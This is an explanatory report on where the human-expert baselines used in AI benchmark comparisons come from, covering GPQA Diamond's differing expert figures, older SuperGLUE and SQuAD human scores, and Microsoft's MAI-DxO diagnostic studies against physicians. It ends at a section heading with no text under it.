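# Comparing AI reasoning models with human experts: where the published figures come from and how reliable they are

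## What a comparison between a model and human experts consists of

AI companies and researchers who test models often report that a model matches or beats human experts at some kind of work, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Nearly every such claim is based on two scores, one for the experts and one for the model. Different people usually produce the two scores, at different times and by different methods, but most readers see them side by side in a chart that leaves out the methods.

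Most of the models in these comparisons are now reasoning models. These are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that are further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the early reasoning model o1, reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem.

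### The parts of a comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One often-cited benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. One question is which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell two short-lived quantum states apart. Marking is mechanical and uses an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. For its *GPQA Diamond* page, the independent evaluator Vals AI tells each model to end its reply with a set phrase and a letter, then uses a script to search for that pattern. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same benchmark, used as a reference point for a model's score.

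Suppose ten experts each answer all 100 questions in a benchmark, and 720 of their 1,000 answers match the answer key. The expert baseline is 72%. A model answers each question once, and 81 of its answers match the key, so it scores 81%. It would be fair to report that the model beat the experts by nine percentage points. But two of the ten experts may have scored above 81%, in which case the model beat the average expert and lost to the best ones.

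Factors other than ability can create or hide a gap of that size. Some of the gap may be chance, since another hundred questions on the same subjects would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If five answers in the answer key are wrong, an expert who answers those questions correctly loses five points. The questions or answers may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, so some benchmark makers keep a held-out set of questions away from developers. The model may also have worked inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated steps, while the experts had only pen and paper.

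The model's score also depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt, and testers often average it over several runs because the model can answer the same question differently each time. A majority vote takes many attempts at a question and scores only the most frequent answer. If the correct answer is C and five attempts produce C, C, B, C and A, the model gets 0.6 points under averaged pass@1 and 1 point under a majority vote. If the correct answer is A and the attempts produce B, B, A, B and C, it gets 0.2 points under averaged pass@1 and none under a majority vote. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the rest.

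In OpenAI's figures for o1, a vote over 64 attempts raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American exam for strong high-school mathematicians, from 74.4% to 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond the gain was under one point, and on that test's biology questions the score fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. Ten experts who each work alone are closer to the pass@1 (single-attempt) condition, so pass@1 is usually the fairer figure to compare with their average.

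### Where the figures appear

These figures appear in four kinds of document. The human score often comes from the paper that introduces the benchmark. For example, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) presented eight English-language tasks and estimated human performance at 89.8, compared with 71.5 for the best model trained for the paper.

Many model scores are developer-reported, meaning that the developer published them in a release post or in a system card, the longer technical document that often accompanies a new model. A release post may also include a new human score. For o1, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond and reported that the model outscored them.

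An independent evaluation is a test run by an organization other than the model's developer. The evaluator typically tests many models with the same procedure, and its results page may not include human scores. For example, Vals AI's table for GPQA Diamond ranks 138 models but has no row for human experts.

Finally, indexes and leaderboards repeat numbers that others produced. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, charts the best model of each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the baseline. The invented model above, which scored 81 against the experts' 72, would appear as 112.5%, and the chart would show neither score. The choice of baseline can change this percentage considerably. Expert figures for GPQA Diamond include just under 70%, in a press report that Human Progress quotes, and 81.2%, which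 R&D World takes from the Stanford index.

### Early claims of superhuman performance

Researchers were comparing language models with human scores before reasoning models existed. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released more than 100,000 reading questions that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had written about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the article. They reported human performance of 86.8% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper on SQuAD's successor, listed human scores for the original dataset of 91.2 on F1 and 82.3 on exact match, which gives no partial credit.

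In January 2018 a Microsoft system scored 82.650 on exact match, about a third of a point above the human score. In *Microsoft AI Model Surpasses Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the trade site eWeek, Hernandez (2018) wrote that the company's researchers had crossed a significant threshold. Microsoft later used the milder word "parity".

GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, was released in 2018, and little more than a year later the best system passed its human estimate, by 88.4 to 87.1. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement and expected its gap of nearly 20 points between models and humans to be difficult to close, but it closed in about twenty months. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 against the human 89.8, and that several DeBERTa models combined had reached 90.3. A Google model had also passed the human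 score by then, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes the same human score, with a warning that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. Microsoft also cautioned that DeBERTa was by no means at the level of human language understanding.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU), were obtained. It counts ten SuperGLUE tasks, including two diagnostic sets. On seven of them, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered in full.

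The scoring differed as well. For most tasks the human score was a majority vote among several workers, and for one it was an average of individual scores. On the original SQuAD, researchers marked one worker's answer against the answers of other workers. That probably understates human ability, because two sensible readers can highlight slightly different stretches of text. Four of the tasks give an idea of the spread:

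| Task | Human score | Best system | Test questions people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | 166 of 166 | not given |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news item) | 91.7 | 96.4 | 10,000 of 10,000 | $3.60 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | not given |

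Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains some of the low human scores, but they have no experiment to show it. Faulty answer keys are easier to document. For a MultiRC question about what affects a change in an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it.

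They also asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen to answer six WiC items. On three of the six, the majority disagreed with the answer key. The paper uses all three elsewhere as examples of doubtful labels, so the exercise is good evidence that such items exist but little evidence of how common they are.

Flawed test items can hurt people and systems unequally. A system trained on many examples from the same source can learn the labellers' habits. In one SuperGLUE task, a negated phrase is usually labelled "false" even where the text leaves the matter open, so a careful reader can be marked wrong where a system that has learned the pattern is marked right. An earlier study of GLUE by Nangia and Bowman, which Tedeschi and colleagues cite, supports this. On questions where all five human annotators agreed, the gap between people and systems widened in people's favour by more than three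 points on average. Some choices in the comparison did favour people, since a vote among five workers usually scores higher than one worker alone.

They concluded that nobody had real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and that nobody could show they weren't. SuperGLUE's design also limits what its scores can show about experts, because Wang and colleagues chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and excluded any that needed specialist knowledge. DeBERTa outscored crowdworkers doing general reading tasks. A comparison with experts needs harder questions and specialists to answer them.

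### The position in late 2026

On most exam-style reasoning tests, the best models now score above the published expert figures. As of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Vals AI's table for GPQA Diamond with 95.45%, or about 189 of the 198 questions. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has 50.25% in the same table. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The top ten are within 2.3 points of each other. Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations" on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, along with AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers meant it to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts.

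*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, the older ones more often. How well a benchmark resisted saturation depended on expert curation but not on whether the test data were public. GPQA lasted comparatively long. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, dates its creation to the end of 2023 and its saturation to the winter of 2025, while many other benchmarks last only months.

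Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls the familiar recipe for such tests obsolete. The recipe was text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do in several hours and do better than machines. The article advises benchmark makers to drop at least one of these features. Some of the resulting benchmarks have no expert baseline in the usual sense. For example, FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Other tests use more than text. In one, Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part was first used. The top models scored around 40%, and light experiments suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

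A model can also have a high average score on simple tasks without being reliable at them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from late November, tested 18 models on prompts that people find easy. The best five scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1. The same five averaged 85.8% under a rule that counted only consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task.

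There is therefore little doubt that a model can outscore experts on a written science exam, but it is less clear what the comparison shows. OpenAI said in 2024 that o1's result meant the model was better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Burnham argued similarly on Epoch AI's podcast that a model that does well on GPQA Diamond can answer other self-contained graduate-level science questions. The benchmark could not show how much that helps a working scientist. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable. If told in 2020 that AI would solve questions of this kind, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger economic effects than had occurred when models scored about 50% on GPQA. Adamczewski suspects that long, complicated real-world work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark.

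## The expert accuracy figures for GPQA Diamond, and where each comes from

A chart that compares a model with experts on GPQA Diamond may show expert accuracy as 65%, about 70%, 74% or 81.2%. All four figures come from two groups of people. One group checked the questions for the researchers who built GPQA, and the other answered Diamond questions for OpenAI in 2024. The choice of figure can determine whether a model appears to outperform the experts. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question, which is higher than three of the figures but lower than 81.2%.

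### The full set and the Diamond subset

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), released in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, chemistry and physics. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from outside the field should still fail after searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, reports that skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes spent on average. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%.

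The experts behind the 65% figure are therefore people who answered questions in their own field and who may still have been students. Other accounts often omit that they may have been students. The leaderboard site Steel.dev, for example, describes the same people as "domain experts with PhDs".

Experts working in their own field scored 65%, partly because of errors they recognized afterwards. The 74% figure is an attempt to exclude those errors, but accounts differ on what they were. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, the 74% leaves out questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Steel.dev mentions only "identified mistakes", which could also mean the experts' own mistakes.

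Leaving out a flawed question is fair to both experts and models, since it would change a model's score too. Forgiving an expert who misread a question and noticed only after seeing the answer helps only the experts, because testers don't let a model take back a wrong answer. Either way, the 74% is an adjusted score and the model scores beside it are unadjusted, so the 65% is closer in method to a model's score.

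Both figures describe the full set, but most companies now report scores on the 198 Diamond questions. According to Vals AI, a question qualifies for Diamond if the expert validators (specialists who checked it by answering it) got it right and no more than one of three non-experts did. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* specifies two experts per question and calls Diamond the hardest part of GPQA. That is true for non-experts, but the rule makes Diamond easier for specialists because it selects questions that specialists have already answered correctly. We would therefore expect experts to score above 65% on Diamond, and the published Diamond figures are higher than that.

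### The validators' score of 81.2%

Stanford HAI's 2026 index compares models with a baseline of 81.2%, which it labels "expert human validators". These validators' answers helped determine which questions went into GPQA Diamond.

If both validators had answered every Diamond question correctly, as short descriptions of the selection rule suggest, their score would be 100%. A score of 81.2% means that about 74 of their 396 answers (two for each of 198 questions) were wrong, so the real rule must have been looser. Perhaps the makers also kept questions that one validator missed but accepted as sound after reading the solution. That would fit with the second look behind the 74% figure.

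Even under a looser rule, choosing questions by expert agreement raises the scores of the experts whose answers were used to choose them. Suppose, for example, that 100 questions are equally hard and any expert has a 65% chance of getting each one right. If two experts answer every question, both will be right on about 42 questions (65% of 65%), only one will be right on about 46, and both will be wrong on about 12.

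If the makers keep only the 42 questions that both experts got right, those two experts have a perfect score on the new test. A third expert of the same ability would still score 65%, because the 42 questions are no easier than the 58 that the makers removed. The first two experts' perfect score is partly luck, because the makers dropped every question that either of them got wrong.

Now suppose the makers also keep 25 of the 46 questions that one checker missed. The new test has 67 questions, and the checkers got 109 of their 134 answers right, or 81%. This is almost the same as the validators' figure for Diamond, while the third expert still gets 65%.

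Real questions are not equally hard, so selection also changes the test itself. In a set of 200 questions, experts might get 100 clear ones right 90% of the time and 100 obscure or badly worded ones right 40% of the time, which again averages 65%. Two checkers will both be right on about 81 of the clear questions and 16 of the bad ones, leaving a 97-question test. A new expert will score about 82% on it, because most of the bad questions are gone. This gain is real, in the sense that any other expert would share it.

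Both effects probably contributed to the 81.2% figure for GPQA Diamond, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much each contributed. To separate them, someone would have to give the Diamond questions to experts who had no part in choosing them.

### The PhDs whom OpenAI recruited

OpenAI did roughly this for the release of o1 in September 2024. Its experts scored about 70%, a little above the 65% for the full set and more than ten points below the validators. One would expect this pattern if luck in the selection accounts for much of the 81.2%. But the conditions of the two tests may also have differed, and OpenAI published very little about its own.

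OpenAI's post describes them only as "experts with PhDs" and reports that no model before o1 had surpassed them. The text does not even include the experts' score, which readers seem to have taken from one of the post's charts. It also leaves out:

- how many experts took part, and how many questions each of them answered
- whether chemists answered the chemistry questions, or anyone answered anything
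- how long they had
- whether they could use the web, reference books or a calculator

Any of these could move the score by several points. The match between expert and question probably matters most, since GPQA questions are meant to be hard for people from other fields. If PhDs scored 81% on Diamond questions in their own field and 34% on the rest, a panel would average about 70% with slightly under a quarter of its answers coming from people outside their field. That alone would explain the whole gap between OpenAI's experts and the validators, even if luck played no part in the selection. The post doesn't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

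Some later accounts add details that are not in OpenAI's o1 post. For example, R&D World's report on o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, describes roughly 70% as typical of "an expert Ph.D. in their own domain", which may be true of OpenAI's panel.

The post gives more detail about the model, saying that OpenAI ran o1 at its highest compute setting and reporting both its single-attempt and majority-vote scores. o1 was therefore tested under its best conditions and compared with people whose test conditions are unknown. The gap between them on a single attempt is about 15 of the 198 questions, without allowing for chance.

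OpenAI says in the first paragraph of the post that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on the benchmark. Further down, it sensibly cautions that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. But that caveat is about what the benchmark measures, and it would apply even if OpenAI had described its experts in full.

The 81.2% figure for Diamond is probably too high for a specialist who has never seen the questions, because the way the questions were selected favoured the validators' lucky answers. OpenAI's figure of about 70% may be too low, if some of its PhDs worked outside their field or in a hurry. The accuracy of a specialist working in their own field is probably between the two, and the published information does not narrow it down much further.

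### Figures credited to the wrong source

People now cite the 69.7% figure from OpenAI's experts as if it came from GPQA's makers. One example is the *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks on a UK government software site. Many people who test models will see this page before they see any paper. The top of the page gives 65% as the accuracy of PhD-level experts, but a note under the results reads, "Human expert baseline from the paper is 69.7% accuracy".

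The page gives two expert baselines and implies that both come from the same source. The first does come from GPQA's makers, but the second matches the score of the experts OpenAI recruited about ten months after GPQA came out.

On this page the mix-up affects how a reader would judge a model. The page reports a December 2025 run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, far below the 86.6% that Vals AI lists for it. GPT-5.1 appears to have just matched the experts if the reader uses the 65% at the top of the page, but to be more than four points behind if they use the figure in the note. Neither is a good baseline here. The 65% is for the full set, and the run used only Diamond questions.

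OpenAI's own researchers have also attributed the 70% expert baseline to GPQA's paper. In *FrontierScience*, which introduces a new science benchmark, Wang, Lin and colleagues cite that paper for the statement that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%". OpenAI's accompanying post, *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), repeats the comparison and adds that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. But the baseline of about 70% appears to come from OpenAI's 2024 panel, so nobody could have compared GPT-4 with it in November 2023.

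GPT-4's 39% is far below both 65% and 70%, so the conclusion about it holds either way. But the source affects how trustworthy the baseline looks. A reader who sees a citation to an academic paper will assume that the paper explains who the experts were and how they worked. The 70% comes from a company that was releasing a model, and the company's explanation is a single sentence.

The opposite mistake is to attach full-set figures to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page describes the subset as the most challenging 198 questions, on which PhD experts reach 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. The 34% figure cannot be right for Diamond if the selection rule that Vals AI describes is correct. Under that rule, at most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly, so their average cannot be higher than 33.3%. The 65% figure is also too low for Diamond, judging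 by the results of both groups of experts who answered those questions. The page therefore understates the experts' accuracy on Diamond and overstates the models' lead.

### Which models passed which figure

When models overtook experts depends on which expert figure is used. The table lists the first OpenAI model to pass each one. All the model scores are for GPQA Diamond, even where the expert figure is for the full GPQA set.

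| Expert figure | Whose score | Question set | First OpenAI model above it | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's experts | Full set | o1-preview, September 2024 | 73.3% |
| About 70% | PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | o1-preview, September 2024 | 73.3% |
| 74% | GPQA's experts, after adjustment | Full set | o1, September 2024 | 77.3% |
| 81.2% | GPQA's expert validators | Diamond | o3, December 2024 | 87.7% |

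The 65% and 74% rows compare scores on different question sets, so they are weak evidence about who is better. They are in the table because people quote these figures next to Diamond scores. o1-preview was the version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. The o1 score in the table is from a model the company was still preparing for release.

If OpenAI had used the validators' score as its baseline that September, it would have reported that o1 was four points short of expert level. Even with a majority vote, o1 scored only 78.0%, which is still below the validators. Voting does change how o1-preview compares with the 74% figure. It scores just below 74% with a single attempt and 78.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

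The date a model first passed the 81.2% figure also depends on what counts as passing. Stanford HAI names o3 as the first model to pass it, with 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI had announced o3 by then but was offering it only to outside safety testers. The programmer Simon Willison's notes, taken during the announcement, include a chart with o3 at 87.7%, o1 at 78.0% and o1-preview at 78.3%. The o1 and o1-preview scores match the majority-vote results from September, so the 87.7% may also come from many attempts per question.

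OpenAI later reported a lower score for o3 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025). Its table of results without tools lists o3 at 83.3%, the smaller o4-mini at 81.4% and GPT-5 at 85.7%. All three scores are above the validators' 81.2%, though o4-mini's margin is equivalent to less than half a question. GPT-5 was therefore not the first OpenAI model to score higher than the validators.

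Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have been the first publicly available model to pass 81.2% with a single attempt, in March 2025. TechRepublic's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro is Better at Coding, Math & Science* gives its score as 84.0%. Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement says the model led on GPQA without majority voting or similar techniques. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored higher than the validators, with 84.8% according to R&D World, but it worked on each question several times in parallel.

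Many 2025 models scored so close to this baseline that small changes in method decided whether they passed it. A table that Google DeepMind published for a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lists DeepSeek R1 at 81.0%, Grok 3 at 80.2% and Claude Opus 4 at 79.6%, all just below the baseline with single attempts. With multiple attempts, Grok 3 rises to 84.6% and Claude Opus 4 to 83.3%. Reruns by other testers can also change the result. Vals AI measured an early Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.8%, below the baseline. *VeRA* (2026), which averaged five attempts per question, reports 81.9% for GPT-5, less than a point above the baseline.

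These details no longer affect who is ahead. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, above every expert figure in use. The choice of baseline still affects the size of the lead, which is about 31 points over the full-set experts, 27 over OpenAI's PhDs and 15 over the validators. It matters even more in a chart like Stanford HAI's that shows each model as a percentage of the human baseline. The index's best score for 2025, 93.0%, is 115% of its own baseline but would be 133% of OpenAI's and 143% of the full-set figure.

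The index's choice of baseline is reasonable. The validators' score is for the right set of questions and is the highest of the four, so a claim that a model has passed it is less likely to be an exaggeration. However, the way the questions were selected raised the score, and the index does not warn readers of this.

### Scores by subject

An average over 198 questions also hides large differences between subjects. OpenAI's post gives the models' scores by subject, but not the experts'. It doesn't give the number of questions in each subject either, but we can work this out from results published elsewhere. *DualResearch* (2025), a paper on AI research agents, reports that an agent based on o4-mini scored 73.68% in biology, 94.19% in physics and 70.97% in chemistry. These percentages correspond to 14 of 19, 81 of 86 and 66 of 93 questions, and the question counts add up to 198. Weighting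 OpenAI's subject scores by these counts gives its overall scores exactly.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Physics questions contributed most to o1's lead over the experts. They make up 43% of the questions and account for more than half of o1's improvement over GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without reasoning training. On the chemistry and biology questions combined, o1 scored about 65.5%, below the overall average of OpenAI's PhDs.

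The chemists' separate score is unknown, so we can't tell whether they beat o1. If OpenAI's experts scored 70% in every subject, then o1 beat the physicists by 23 points, roughly tied with the biologists and lost to the chemists by five. "PhD-level accuracy" in the 2024 post may therefore have meant far better than PhDs in physics and somewhat worse in chemistry. If the experts also found chemistry hardest, o1 may have been ahead in all three subjects. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its experts' scores by subject.

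The biology score is only a rough measure because there are so few biology questions. Each question is worth more than five percentage points, so the biology scores of GPT-4o and o1 differ by one or two questions.

The strongest models of late 2026 have mostly overcome the weakness in chemistry. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which means about seven wrong answers in the whole test. Even if all seven were in chemistry, it would still score about 92% there, well above any published expert figure. The overall score is a much weaker guarantee for biology, where seven wrong answers out of 19 would mean a score of 63%.

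## How experts are recruited and tested

OpenAI published very little about the PhDs it tested on GPQA Diamond, but other researchers have described their experts in much more detail. Their studies show that human scores depend heavily on test conditions. In medical diagnosis alone, doctors' average accuracy ranges from 20% in one study to 92% in another.

### Choices that raise or lower the human score

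Most researchers define an expert by a qualification, such as a licence or a doctorate, or by years in the job. A stricter definition should raise the human score, and definitions vary widely. GPQA's experts included PhD students. Mercor, whose study of accountants is described below, recruited people with an average of five and a half years of experience, while the professionals behind OpenAI's GDPval benchmark averaged 14 years.

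Experts also score higher when the questions closely match their specialty. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* recruited 30 gastroenterologists, each with more than ten years of experience, to diagnose patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on 40 rare diseases from their own field. Such matching gets expensive when a benchmark covers many fields, because each field needs its own specialists.

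Experts' scores can depend more on which questions are chosen than on which experts are. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (2025), expert physicians correctly diagnosed 92% of a set of emergency department cases. Three versions of ChatGPT scored between 97% and 99%, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis. In a Microsoft study, doctors with a median of 12 years' experience scored 20% on cases from a medical journal that picks them for difficulty.

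More time usually raises the human score too. The gastroenterologists had two weeks to complete each questionnaire of up to ten questions. Microsoft set its doctors no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as they could, an instruction that can hurry people almost as much as a time limit. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

Reference books, web search and colleagues all help the experts. Some researchers forbid these aids for reasons other than giving experts the same conditions as the model. The orthopaedic doctors, for example, diagnosed every case twice on the same day, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. They were not allowed to look anything up between the two rounds, because their own reading could then have explained any improvement.

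Pay probably affects experts' scores as well. A bonus for correct answers should raise them, while a flat fee per question rewards speed. The size of the effect among professionals is largely a guess, because researchers seldom run the same test at two rates of pay.

Differences in practice are easy to overlook. People do better once they have seen sample questions and learned which of their answers were wrong, and developers routinely give their systems the equivalent. Microsoft's team could refine its diagnostic system on 248 earlier cases before running the final version on 56 new ones. The doctors started on those 56 cases without having seen the earlier ones, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right.

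The last choice is how to grade the answers. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) counted a list of up to ten possible diagnoses as correct if any of them was right. Under this rule, a language model scored 59.1% and unassisted clinicians scored 33.6%. When only the first diagnosis on its list counted, the model's score fell to 29%. A lenient rule raises everyone's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. Graders who have to use judgement may also treat an answer differently if they know a machine wrote it, so careful researchers don't tell them who wrote it.

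### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the 21 physicians

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) reported that the company's system had diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into staged exercises.

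A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers each request. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of at least 4 counts as correct.

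Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor, for instance, keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The most accurate version runs several panels and combines their conclusions. It scored 85.5% with OpenAI's o3.

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used a chat window to question the same language model about the same kind of case, and each completed 36 cases on average. They got 19.9% right, and the best physician got 41%.

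Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They did this partly because the journal's cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, and search engines now display AI-generated summaries that might have helped with the diagnosis. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians also had no textbooks or colleagues to consult and could not refer a patient to a specialist.

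The ban probably lowered the physicians' scores, but recruiting only generalists may have lowered them more. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master such a range of cases, and they ask whether the right comparison is with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. They call their physician score a "first-order approximation".

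Some other apparent flaws in the test matter little. MAI-DxO's score covers all 304 cases and the physicians' score only the 56 most recent, but AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so using the same cases for both would probably have widened the gap. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, since the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended. Microsoft's in-house physicians checked the AI grader on 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. They disagreed with it on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

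### What changed in the October 2026 follow-up

Microsoft's researchers published a follow-up study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters described the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), whereas Microsoft had earlier claimed it was more than four times as accurate. The figure fell because this time the physicians could use textbooks and search the web, not because the system had become worse.

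The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives scores for physicians with and without these aids, and for a second set of cases from American emergency departments:

| Study and cases | Physicians' reference material | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases | None | 19.9% | up to 85.5% |
| 2026, journal cases | None | 22% | 83% |
| 2026, journal cases | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
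| 2026, emergency cases | Not given | 47% | 80% |

Reference material raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, which closed less than a quarter of the 61-point gap. The 2025 ban therefore made the physicians look worse than they would in a normal working day, but it was not the main reason they scored lower. If any of them found the original case online, which was the worry in 2025, 36% is too high.

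The follow-up did not resolve the more serious doubt, because the physicians were again generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard and that none took part.

According to the same report, little of the lead depends on MAI-DxO, Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases by itself with a short prompt, and MAI-DxO raised that by about four points while cutting the estimated cost. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5. A generalist working without help would also have scored lower than GPT-5 alone.

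Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers an April study by researchers outside the AI companies, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model in the study matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, so the model had to work with incomplete information early on.

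Human scores also can't safely be carried from one study to another, even when both studies call their cases emergency cases. Physicians scored 47% on Microsoft's emergency cases, while expert physicians scored 92% on those in the 2025 study mentioned above.

### Whether to restrict the experts

The argument for restricting experts' use of web search and chatbots is that both sides should take the same test. If the model has no web access, a doctor who searches the web is doing a different and easier task. A physician's score is also harder to interpret if they consulted a chatbot, because the researchers are then partly comparing one AI system with another. When the answers are online, a ban may be the only simple way to make sure that people diagnose the case instead of looking up the answer.

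The argument against barring experts from using references or consulting colleagues is that professionals don't work that way. Knowing where to look and when to ask someone else is part of their skill. A primary care doctor who reads a strange case and refers the patient to the right specialist has done the job well, but Microsoft's test had no way to count that as a success. Taking away a doctor's textbook also doesn't fully equalize resources, because a language model has absorbed a great deal of medical text in training.

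Whether a test should restrict doctors' access to reference books and referrals depends on the claim being tested. Doctors should be restricted if the claim is that a model has better diagnostic knowledge than a doctor working from memory and reasoning alone. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know how the model compares with its current care, including referrals and reference books. Readers can be misled when a company runs the first kind of test and they mistake it for the second.

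Researchers can avoid some of the conflict by using cases that have never been published. Experts can't look up the answer to a case taken from private hospital records, so there is less reason to forbid searching. Microsoft and Beth Israel are working on a study that will use current patients instead. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, with specialist consultations where needed, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with those of the patients' own doctors.

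### Mercor's twelve accountants

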